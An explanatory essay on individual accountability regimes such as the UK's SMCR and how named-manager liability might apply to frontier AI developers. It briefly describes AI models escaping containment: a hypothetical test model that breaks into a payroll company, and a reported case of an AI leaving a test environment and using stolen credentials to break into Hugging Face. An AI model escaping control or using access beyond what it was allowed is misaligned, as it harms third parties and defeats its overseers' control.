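# Individual accountability regimes and named senior managers for AI risk

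## What an individual accountability regime is and why it is proposed for AI companies

An individual accountability regime makes named people in a company personally answerable to a public authority for defined areas of risk. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, the authority can look up who was responsible for it, ask what they did to prevent it, and punish them if the answer is poor. The best-known example is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Some people want to adapt it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

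### The problem in banking

The UK already regulated individual bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Approved Persons Regime, anyone taking a senior post at a bank first needed the regulator's approval. Lord Turnbull, a former member of the inquiry described below, told the House of Lords that the regime controlled only entry into senior posts and sometimes failed even at that, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013). He cited the case of Paul Flowers, the Methodist minister who had chaired the Co-operative Bank.

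When the banks failed, regulators had a list of approved executives but hardly any way to tie a particular failure to one of them. The state's cash outlay on rescues peaked at £133 billion. HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013) concedes that the crisis exposed the lack of an effective way to sanction the people responsible, and cites the regulator's report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013), a peer who tried to count the individuals who had faced consequences found one who had been fined and one who had agreed not to practise.

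Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after bank staff were found to have rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, describes two excuses that senior bankers used repeatedly: that they did not know what was happening, and that everybody had taken part in the decision, so no one person was to blame. The Commission called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

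The Commission thought the executives' ignorance was sometimes deliberate. It said they knew the regulator could not punish them for what they had not seen, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". A rule that punishes executives only for what they can be shown to have known gives them a reason to know less. This is probably the most important idea in the report, and it also matters for AI.

The Commission proposed that banks settle responsibility in advance by assigning each key activity and risk to a specific senior person, who would formally accept it. Committees could still make decisions and managers could still delegate tasks, but the named person would remain responsible. The Commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It also wanted the assignments to match the real distribution of power inside the bank, and it did not want any named person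 to report to anyone in the UK organisation who was not also named. It said the new regime could not resolve the problems of banking standards, only contribute to resolving them.

The government accepted the main recommendations, and Parliament legislated at the end of 2013. The rules took effect in March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and certain investment firms. A law-firm guide, Latham & Watkins' *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, gives 9 December 2019 as the start date for the many smaller or simpler firms that only the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises. The FCA, which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are sound.

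### The three parts, and a failed computer migration

The FCA's *Overview of the senior managers and certification regime* lists three elements: rules for senior managers, rules for certified staff, and conduct rules for nearly everyone. To see how they work together, suppose a bank moves five million customer accounts to a new computer system over a weekend. On Monday many customers cannot log in, and some can see strangers' balances.

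The regulator starts with the bank's senior managers, each of whom needed its approval before taking the job. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which records what that person answers for. Some entries are prescribed responsibilities, which are duties listed in the rules that the bank must assign to someone. The responsibilities map shows how responsibilities are divided across the whole firm and where they meet. These documents show that the chief operating officer answers for the bank's technology, so she is the named manager for this failure. She remains accountable even though the board approved the date and an outside supplier did most of the work.

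Being named does not make her guilty. Under what UK law calls the duty of responsibility, the regulator can sanction her if the bank broke a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reasonable steps are what a competent person in her position could be expected to do, judged on what was known at the time. If she demanded the test results, had someone independent check them, and postponed the switch once because the results were bad, she may not be liable, even though the weekend was a disaster. She can be sanctioned if she took the supplier's word that everything was ready.

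The head of testing sits below her. The bank, rather than the regulator, had to certify him by recording its judgement that he was fit and proper (honest, competent and financially sound) for a job in which he could cause serious harm. It had to repeat that judgement every year. If he had never tested anything on this scale, the bank was at fault for certifying him. The Commission also wanted a named senior person to answer for certification.

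Conduct rules set basic standards, such as acting with integrity, for almost all staff except those in purely administrative roles. An engineer who deleted failing test results to keep a project on schedule would breach them.

Firms vet the people below senior manager level so that regulators can concentrate on the few at the top, as Latham & Watkins point out. Senior managers also depend on the people below them. A chief operating officer can hardly take reasonable steps if her testers are incompetent or her engineers hide things from her. When the FCA (2013) set out its plans for the regime, it wanted departing managers to write a handover certificate telling their successors about open problems. Without something like this, if the chief operating officer changed halfway through the migration, the old and new officers would each blame the other.

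According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the government intends to take the certification part of the regime out of the statute so that regulators can run it more flexibly.

### How this differs from fines and directors' duties

Shareholders would bear a fine on the bank for the same weekend, and most of them had nothing to do with the migration. The Transparency Task Force's *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), written by a campaign group that opposes weakening the SMCR, makes the usual argument that firms absorb fines as a cost of doing business and the people who caused the problem lose nothing. The first claim is plausible for large firms. The second need not be true, because a company can dismiss an executive or cut her bonus after a fine, but the company decides whether to do so. Under an individual accountability regime,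 a public authority can act against her directly by fining her, restricting what she may do, or banning her from the industry.

Directors' duties are different again because directors owe them to the company. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, as Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) summarises it, directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, exercise independent judgement, and use reasonable care, skill and diligence. If they breach these duties, the company, or shareholders acting for it, would ordinarily sue. This works tolerably when a director's carelessness loses the shareholders money, but badly when a risky decision benefits the shareholders and the losses fall on somebody else. The Commission thought banking had this problem, and found that institutional shareholders had reason to push boards towards more risk.

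According to Mondaq's *Corporate Liability Redefined*, since 29 June 2026 a company in England and Wales can be guilty of an offence that one of its senior managers committed while acting within their authority. "Senior manager" here means anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, whether or not they are on the SMCR's list of approved people. The law makes companies easier to convict but gives executives no new duties.

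### What AI developers decide, and who answers for it now

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York have both passed laws on such companies. According to Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later modifications. They place heavier duties on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue together with their affiliates.

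Both laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human involvement; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was publicly available anyway does not count.

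An AI developer decides which models to train, how far to develop them, and how freely its own staff and systems may use a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. It also decides when to release the model, what safeguards to include, and how well to protect the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy.

Under the two state laws, the company is responsible for all of this. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation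 and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

Neither law makes an executive answerable. New York comes closest to requiring names. Large developers there must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services that lists their main owners and gives three points of contact. The filing does not make those three people responsible for any area of risk, and the department will leave their details out of the list it publishes.

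In a *Fortune* commentary of October 2026, Giorgos Tsetis argues that AI executives can make billions from a decision and risk nothing personally if it endangers the public, while an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable (Tsetis 2026). He calls company penalties "just another line item". Tsetis cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and writes that his own legal responsibility for the product kept him awake at night in a useful way. He also invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He welcomes the accord that leaders of several large AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which promises internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but notes that it is voluntary.

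His claim that nothing holds the people at the top personally accountable is a little strong, since executives remain subject to general law, but it correctly describes the state laws on frontier AI. His evidence that personal liability makes companies safer is weaker. It comes from his own experience at one company, selling a product whose possible harms are much better understood than those of a new AI model. His investments give him reasons both to oppose personal liability, which might frighten the executives he backs, and to support it, since he argues that accountability builds the consumer trust from which their companies would profit.

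Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings, or hide problems from regulators. He leaves open whether these should be civil or criminal. His proposal is not quite an individual accountability regime either, because no one accepts responsibility for an area of risk beforehand. To the extent that his test depends on what leaders knew, it has the blindfold problem, because an executive who arranges not to hear from the safety team has not ignored its warnings. The SMCR was meant to close that gap by judging managers on what a competent person in the post would have found out.

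The financial regime, however, is an incomplete model for AI companies. The SMCR already covers banks that use AI, but David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *Investment Week* in November 2026 that the FCA's published findings on good practice in AI use did little to clarify what it expects. If the FCA finds this hard to explain to banks after a decade of running the regime, a new authority would find it harder to explain to companies whose whole business is AI.

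### Three views

Some people want to make individuals at AI companies liable because the person who decides whether to release a model stands to gain from releasing it, and a penalty on the company does not reliably reach that person. They expect a named manager who could be penalized personally to ask for the test results, fund the safety team, and sometimes refuse to release a model.

Others would make only companies liable, as California and New York have done. A company can change its systems and pay for harm on a scale that no individual could. On this view, many people shape a model over many months, so holding one of them responsible risks creating a scapegoat while the organisation carries on as before.

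Critics also argue that personal liability leads good people to refuse the jobs that carry it or move to a country without it. They argue that those who stay stop writing down their doubts because a regulator may one day read them. Banks threatened to relocate in 2013. The Commission replied that policy-makers should be aware of the risk but not be "held hostage" by it. That is reasonable, but it does not show how large the risk is.

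Tsetis and his opponents disagree about how personal liability affects candour. Tsetis says that it makes leaders want to hear about problems early, before anyone has smoothed them over. His opponents say that it teaches people to keep problems off paper. The Commission's findings are good evidence that bankers who faced no personal liability preferred not to know about problems, but they cannot show that bankers who did face it would have wanted to find out.

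## What the UK regime has done since 2016

The ten years since March 2016 provide some evidence of how bankers behave once they are personally liable, but much of it comes from asking firms whether they behave better. The regulators have also seldom used their new powers.

### The burden of proof

Parliament's original rule, in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, was harsher than the one that now applies. When a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would be guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In the case of the bank whose computer migration failed, the regulator would have had to show that the bank broke a rule and that the chief operating officer was responsible for technology. She would then have had to prove that she had demanded the test results and acted on them. The Commission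 had asked for this reversal of the burden of proof because outsiders find it very hard to prove who was at fault inside a large organisation.

The reversed burden of proof never took effect. In October 2015 the Treasury, which wanted to extend the regime from banks to the rest of the financial sector, announced that it would replace it with the present duty of responsibility. The Treasury argued that a presumption against the manager would be disproportionate for tens of thousands of mostly small firms. Some lawyers also doubted that the presumption was compatible with the right to a fair trial. Since May 2016 the regulator has had to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

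Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA at the time, said that dropping the reversed burden of proof made little difference to the substance of the regime. Managers do have the same duties under either rule, but the change matters more when records are thin. Under the reversed burden, a manager who could produce no record of her decisions would probably have lost. Now she has a fair chance of winning, because the regulator must build its case from whatever documents the bank kept. Nobody can say how many cases the change has affected, since managers facing the original rule might have kept better notes.

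### How often the regulators have acted

The regime applied to 811 banks, building societies and credit unions from March 2016, to 546 insurers from December 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms from December 2019, according to an FCA answer to a freedom-of-information request. In another answer, the FCA (2020) said 69,805 people held approval for senior management jobs in May 2020.

Most public figures on enforcement come from requests of the same kind. Bovill, a regulatory consultancy, made several, and its results appear in Lawther's *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime ‘fit for purpose’?* (2020) and Financial Reporter's *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms* (2021). Later figures are in City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, and the FCA gave its own total in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review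 Consultation Paper* (2025).

| Period | Investigations opened | Results by the end of the period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 | 1 fine; 11 closed without action | Lawther |
| 2016 to mid-November 2021 | 54 | 2 penalties; 65% unresolved | Financial Reporter |
| 2017 to 2024 | 68 | 2 people given final notices; about half closed | City AM |
| 2016 to 8 July 2025 | 98 | 8 fines, 6 of them with bans; 22 ongoing | FCA |

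These figures are only roughly comparable because the requests were worded differently. The FCA's 2025 total is also broader, as it covers suspected breaches of the conduct rules, which bind ordinary staff as well as senior managers. Some of the eight fines may therefore have gone to more junior staff. The total excludes penalties that the FCA had decided on but that were still open to appeal. If 22 of the 98 investigations were still running, 76 had finished, and roughly one in ten of those led to a fine.

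The proportion of cases that led to action is lower for senior managers alone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained figures for 2022 to October 2024 showing that the FCA closed 28 cases without action and acted in two. The FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024, and closed six, ten and 16 over the same periods.

Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, explained to a House of Lords committee that the FCA had historically investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door" without sorting them firmly enough first. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, told the same committee that only a third of the cases it opens should end without action. Judging by the figures for senior managers, the FCA was far from meeting that target.

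The FCA has opened more of these cases since then. Ashurst, another law firm, reports that the FCA began investigating 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven senior managers, three of whom were chief executives.

Senior managers make up a small part of the FCA's work against individuals. In March 2022 they accounted for 47 of its 374 open investigations into individuals, according to a count published by Mondaq. The low share partly reflects how many FCA cases fall outside the regime. Of the 376 cases against firms and individuals that Ashurst counted in July 2025, 178 concerned unauthorised business, in which people offer financial services without permission. The regime does not cover these people because they are not approved managers.

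FCA investigations are slow. Those closed in 2023/24 took 42 months on average, according to HSF Kramer (2025), and almost 60% of open regulatory investigations had been running for more than two years. HSF Kramer also found five recent cases that the FCA finished in under 16 months. These figures cover all FCA enforcement, but there is no obvious reason why cases against senior managers would be quicker, since they depend on what one person knew and did inside a large firm. The FCA expects its smaller caseload to speed up investigations.

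Between 2022 and July 2025 the FCA imposed 26 sanctions on individuals under the old Approved Persons Regime, for misconduct that took place before the new rules applied to them. That is more than three times the number of fines ever imposed under the new conduct rules. Delay must be part of the explanation. Most firms joined the new regime only in December 2019, so if cases take three or four years, many early breaches would only now be reaching a result. But banks joined in 2016, and delay does not explain why there have been so few results against bankers in nine years.

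The FCA fined 18 individuals for misconduct of all kinds in 2025/26, up from 13 the year before, and banned 21, down from 30, according to Linklaters (2026).

### Jes Staley

The only fine in the 2020 figures went to Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter that criticised a senior executive whom Staley had recruited and questioned Staley's part in the matter. He asked the bank's security staff to identify the author, but they failed. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, because a chief executive should have known to stay out of a complaint in which he had a personal interest. They did not find that he lacked integrity. He kept his job, but Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000.

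Staley's second case concerned Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, who had been his client at an earlier bank. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship. Barclays replied in a letter, approved by Staley, that the two men had not been close and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays in December 2015. Emails later showed that they had been close friends and had been in contact in the days before Barclays announced his appointment. In October 2023 the FCA announced its decision to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in financial services. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulators. In June 2025, nearly six years after the letter, the tribunal found that he had acted recklessly and without integrity. It upheld the ban but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

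Staley's two cases are the best known under the regime, but they are poor evidence for its central idea, that managers should be held to account for how well they run their areas. Both concerned his own actions, which left a trail of emails and instructions, rather than a failure to manage a risk in his area. The FCA did not need a statement of responsibilities to establish who was to blame for the letter about him, because he had approved it. The old Approved Persons Regime also required integrity and openness with the regulator, so it would probably have caught him too. Accountability for running an area well, which was the new part in 2016, mattered far more when the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620 in 2023 over a failed computer migration.

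The lesson of the second Staley case for AI companies is probably about candour with regulators. A regulator that relies on a company for information about its unreleased models must be able to punish the person who approved a misleading answer. This seems easier to prove than negligent management, and a regime could cover it without requiring responsibilities maps or statements of responsibilities.

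### What firms report

In 2023, the FCA and the PRA asked for views on the regime and received 140 responses. The FCA combined survey scores with its own reading of the sentiment in responses that did not use the survey. By that method, 89% agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account (2% disagreed), 71% agreed that it had improved safety, soundness and conduct within firms (8% disagreed), and 57% agreed that it had made it easier for firms to discipline their own staff (12% disagreed).

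All of this evidence is self-reported by people who chose to respond. When the Treasury consulted on its own reforms in 2025, most of the respondents it listed were financial firms and their trade associations. A firm that wants less paperwork has some reason to praise accountability before asking for cuts. But firms also pay for the regime, and the consultation was their chance to tell the people in charge if they thought it useless.

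The 89% deserves more weight than the 71%, because respondents can see whether their firm now has a document recording who answers for what. To know whether conduct has improved, they would need to compare it with how the firm would have behaved without the regime, which nobody can observe. The PRA's favourable 2020 evaluation also relied heavily on what firms and their managers reported.

In their comments, some respondents reported that non-executive directors, who sit on the board without running the business, challenged executives more firmly once their own responsibilities were clear. Others found that boards now looked to the named manager for answers about that manager's area. A minority described senior managers working in silos and protecting themselves when they should have been cooperating in the interests of the firm and its customers. The FCA did not think this called for any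 change. Such behaviour would be a serious drawback for an AI developer, because the people who train a model, test it and guard its weights have to tell one another about problems early.

There is also a little evidence on whether the regime puts people off senior jobs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises responses to its consultation, in which several firms reported that the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. They also blamed slow approvals, slow reference checks and rules that delay part of executives' pay. These are employers' impressions of why candidates turned them down.

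According to FCA data described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the number of senior management roles held fell by more than 7,000 between 2021 and August 2025. The drop among people aged 25 to 34 was almost 35%. Fear of liability could explain this pattern, but so could mergers, closures or firms deciding to name fewer people. If fear were the main cause, one would expect the people who could most easily retire to leave first, but the number of holders aged 65 or over rose by about 1,000.

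### Did the rules work, or did nobody enforce them?

Supporters of the regime can attribute the small number of sanctions to managers taking their duties seriously, which left little to punish. Critics, including those who want a tougher regime, can say that the regulators never really tried to enforce it. *Financial Reporter* published the view that the regime "currently lacks bite".

The investigation figures are weaker evidence for the optimistic explanation than they seem. New cases against senior managers fell to one in the first ten months of 2024, while the FCA was deliberately shrinking its whole caseload, from 591 open cases in 2023 to 376 in July 2025 on Ashurst's figures. The fall therefore reflects the FCA's priorities and is little evidence of how managers behaved. The 28 cases that ended without action are also ambiguous. Some of those managers may have taken reasonable steps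 and been able to prove it, but Alder said the FCA had taken on too many cases, and he did not claim that its investigations had found the firms well run.

The pessimistic explanation has stronger support. Several respondents to the 2023 exercise complained of too few results against individuals and worried that the threat would lose its deterrent effect. The FCA replied that the regime is meant to improve culture, is a standard part of supervision, and "should not be seen as primarily an enforcement tool", although it accepted that deterrence requires enforcement. This reply warrants a little suspicion, since a regulator with eight fines would be likely to say it, but it has some substance. A supervisor worried about a bank's technology can look up the responsible person and ask her to explain, and the enforcement figures don't include those conversations.

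An investigation is also a punishment, whatever its result. Respondents stressed that cases lasting for years damage people's careers and wellbeing. A chief executive who watches a colleague go through one may well become more careful, but investigations are a bad way to deter people because they fall as heavily on managers who took reasonable steps as on those who did not. If 28 out of 30 managers are investigated with no finding against them, other managers may conclude that being careful does not help much.

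The regime's staggered introduction offers a better test than another survey of firms' opinions. It applied to banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019. A researcher could compare customer complaints, losses or compliance failures at banks and insurers during the years when the regime covered only banks. The comparison would be imperfect, because banks were also adapting to new capital rules and other reforms that followed the financial crisis.

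On the evidence here, the regime has probably made it clearer inside firms who is responsible for what, which is useful and was the Commission's first aim. The claim that it has prevented failures relies on firms' own accounts, and very few cases support the claim that it has punished the people responsible for failures.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government began reviewing the regime in December 2022. In July 2025, when it adopted a strategy for growth in financial services, it set a goal of working with the FCA and the PRA to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability "robust".

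The changes come in two phases, because the regulators can alter their own rules but only Parliament can alter the statute. The regulators finished Phase 1 in April 2026. When someone stands in for an absent senior manager, the firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application, whereas before it needed the regulator's decision within that time. Firms may also submit updated statements of responsibilities every six months instead of each time something changes. The PRA refused requests for a longer period of cover because firms should plan for departures. It applied the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins, so a firm cannot escape accountability by leaving a job unfilled. Simmons & Simmons, in its *SMCR+ View* for July 2026, described the Phase 1 changes as "just being tweaks".

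The PRA also cut its median time for deciding on a senior manager from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

Phase 2 is much larger. The regulators published their proposals on 22 October 2026, and National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) sets them out. The proposals would abolish certification and let firms appoint some senior managers, such as the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. Firms would do the checks themselves, but these managers would still appear on the public register and owe the same duty of responsibility.

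Chief executives, chairs, chief finance officers and chief risk officers would still need approval in advance. Chief operations officers would too, because of the operational risks from AI and cyber incidents, though the regulators intend to review this after two years.

Firms would still have to keep statements of responsibilities and a responsibilities map up to date, but would show them to the regulators only on request. The FCA would keep prescribed responsibilities only for the senior managers regime itself, financial crime and client assets, plus oversight of outsourced internal audit at the largest firms. It would also abolish two categories of senior manager that, in the regulators' view, firms had used as catch-alls. The remaining senior managers would take over the responsibilities of those no longer covered. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) notes that the FCA would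 let senior managers rely more on delegation and layers of management to show that they are in control.

The FCA estimates that compliance costs firms £434.5 million a year and expects the changes to cut this by about 53%, or about £230 million, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Ending certification would account for £133 million of the saving. The current cost averages less than £9,000 a year for each of the roughly 50,000 firms in the regime, though large banks almost certainly pay far more.

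The government's reasons for the cuts are relevant to drafting a law for AI companies. HM Treasury explains that Parliament put detailed requirements into the 2013 statute because few people trusted the financial regulators after the crisis. Ten years later, it argues, several of those requirements add cost without improving governance or conduct, and the regulators cannot adjust them. A new AI authority would also lack a track record to justify trust, which is a reason to write the details into law. But such details can be slow to remove. In the financial regime, removing some of them has taken from 2022 until at least 2027. The Treasury's evidence that they don't improve governance or conduct, however, comes largely from the firms that have to comply with them.

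A minority of respondents to the Treasury worried that the changes would lead firms to appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company, or that having fewer named managers would leave some risks without a clear owner. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* raised a similar concern about letting firms do their own vetting. The regulators accept that a lighter burden may increase risk in some areas, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026).

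The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The regulators plan to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026. Until then the existing rules apply in full.

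## Choosing the kind of liability and who enforces it

A country can name responsible managers, as the UK does, without copying the UK's fines and bans. Singapore and Hong Kong added no new penalties. Australia relies mostly on disqualification and lost bonuses, while Ireland follows the UK model closely. The UK went further for social media companies and made certain failures by managers a crime.

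An imaginary incident helps to compare these choices. A developer tests the hacking skills of an unreleased model on computers that should have no route to the internet. A week earlier, an engineer reported that the computers could get online through a server staff use to download software. The chief technology officer is the named manager for containment, meaning the measures that keep a model away from outside systems. She saw a summary that mentioned "network issues" and asked no questions. The model reaches the internet and breaks into a payroll company, causing $30 million in damage.

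Real incidents have come close to this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google have since made similar disclosures.

### Guidance without new liability

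The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on individual accountability that took effect in September 2021. It expects financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions, check that they are fit for the job, and make clear who reports to whom. Ignoring the guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can count it against a firm when assessing how risky the firm is.

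Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission introduced its Managers-in-Charge regime in 2017. Licensed firms must name someone for each of eight core functions, including risk management, information technology and compliance, and submit a chart of reporting lines. The Commission presented the regime as clarifying existing duties. It could already discipline people involved in managing a licensed firm, and could now use the list to identify them.

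Under either design, the authority could summon the chief technology officer and ask why she had not followed up the leak. It could punish her only if some older law allowed it.

The best argument for guidance is that nobody yet knows exactly what competent containment looks like, and an authority can rewrite guidance in months without new legislation. The UK record also supports naming managers more than it supports threatening them with punishment.

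But financial guidance has force because the regulator also licenses the firm. A bank that ignores the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines risks closer supervision and, eventually, the loss of its licence. AI developers generally need no licence to train a model, so the same guidelines would be much weaker if an AI authority issued them.

### Disqualification and lost pay

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. It replaced a similar regime that covered only banks. Its named managers must act with honesty, care and diligence, deal openly with regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of listed financial laws. If they fail, the firm must reduce their deferred bonuses, and the regulators can disqualify them from holding such posts.

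Australian law sets no fine for a manager who merely breaches these duties. In 2020 the government proposed personal penalties of about A$1 million, but it later dropped them. Courts can fine the company, and they can also impose a civil penalty on an individual who was knowingly involved in the company's breach. The chief technology officer in the example was careless but did not knowingly help to break a rule, so she would probably lose her bonus and perhaps her right to hold such a job.

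Disqualification suits AI because it removes a careless person from a dangerous job, and the company cannot bear the penalty for her. Docking her pay depends first on the company, which may not want to penalise an executive it is trying to keep. Disqualification needs a list of posts that require good standing with the authority. Otherwise a disqualified executive could do the same work under another title.

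### Regulatory fines and bans

UK regulators can fine senior managers with no fixed maximum. Ireland's version, the Senior Executive Accountability Regime, began in July 2024 for banks, insurers and some investment firms. The Central Bank of Ireland can fine an individual up to €1 million and disqualify them, but a court must confirm these sanctions.

Ireland also fixed a weakness in its older law, which required the central bank to establish that the firm had broken a rule and then that the individual had participated. Since the 2023 reform, the bank can take action against individuals for breaching their own duties.

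The UK's duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has committed a breach, which matters for AI because developers have so few rules to break. In the example, the developer might have breached California's law if it had departed from its published safety framework. If the framework included no relevant commitment about containment, the chief technology officer could escape liability however careless she was. An AI law could avoid this by giving her a duty of her own, such as keeping containment under effective control. The UK's conduct rules for senior managers already include duties of this kind.

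Regulators can scale penalties to fault, from a warning to a career-ending ban, and can act after a near miss. They also have to meet a lower standard of proof than prosecutors. Regulatory penalties are therefore the strongest option short of prosecution, although cases in UK finance have been few and slow despite these advantages.

### Criminal liability for managers

When the UK government drew up its rules for social media and other online services, it considered copying the SMCR, which it credited in a 2019 white paper with changing the culture of risk management in finance. Before the government had decided, Linklaters objected that ministers wanted to copy only personal liability for the company's failures, without the vetting, the allocation of responsibilities and the standards for other staff. Personal sanctions had existed in banking before and during the financial crisis. The firm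 also warned that companies would nominate a "fall guy" unless the named person had the power to ensure compliance, which perhaps only the chief executive would have.

The government chose narrow criminal offences instead. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. If the company commits an offence by ignoring the request or knowingly giving false information, the manager is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

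After a rebellion by Conservative MPs in January 2023, ministers agreed to go further on children's safety. A company commits an offence if it fails, without reasonable excuse, to carry out certain steps Ofcom has ordered to protect children. An officer is also guilty if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

Prosecutors in these cases have to show that the company defied or misled the regulator and that the manager let it happen. They do not have to persuade a jury that the platform's safety systems were inadequate in general. If the same approach were applied to AI, the chief technology officer would commit a crime if she let the company conceal the leak from investigators or continue testing after an order to stop, but not through poor containment alone. This is the strongest case for criminal liability, because the manager has fair warning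 and the evidence is usually in writing. The drawback is that no manager would face prosecution for the first disaster.

American law has a much harsher model, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which courts can convict executives of certain offences they neither committed nor knew about. The Supreme Court approved it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a company that shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury convicted him even though it could not agree on whether the company was guilty.

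In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again when they returned. He said he had asked a colleague, who told him the responsible vice-president was dealing with it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that the violation occurred, that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about it or intended it. An executive can argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

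If Congress applied the same doctrine to AI break-ins, the chief technology officer would almost certainly be guilty. Executives also couldn't escape liability by staying ignorant. But the doctrine developed under statutes on food, drugs and similar hazards, and it has never been a general rule for executives. Supermarket chains know how to keep rodents out of a warehouse, but AI developers are still learning how to contain their models, so a manager could do everything experts recommended at the time and still be convicted.

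Courts accept convictions without proof of fault partly because the penalties are modest. Park was fined $250, although egg producers convicted under the same food law have gone to jail for three months. Under UK banking law, by contrast, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail has faced up to seven years in prison since 2016, but prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that the conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. There seem to have been no convictions. Legislators who promise long sentences for AI executives should expect prosecutors to face a similar burden of proof.

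### The proposals of 2026

The most obvious federal crime to charge after an AI break-in is hacking, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act's main offences require intentional or knowing access to a computer, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its AI was doing. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, a description that fits nobody in the example.

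Some writers want prosecutors to try anyway. Les Leopold, writing at Common Dreams, acknowledges the gap in the hacking law but wants a federal court to test the law and Congress to amend it if it proves inadequate. He predicts that one serious prosecution could change the industry almost overnight. Another Common Dreams opinion piece, *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk*, looks to state prosecutors because its author does not trust the Trump administration to bring cases in the public interest. Neither article explains how a prosecutor would distinguish a reckless chief executive from one whose staff failed to pass on a warning.

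Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that lawyers on a congressional panel cautioned against inferring a developer's criminal intent from the act of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using other software. The caution seems right, because the agent may pursue aims the developer was trying to prevent. A statute can avoid this problem by punishing recklessness or negligence instead.

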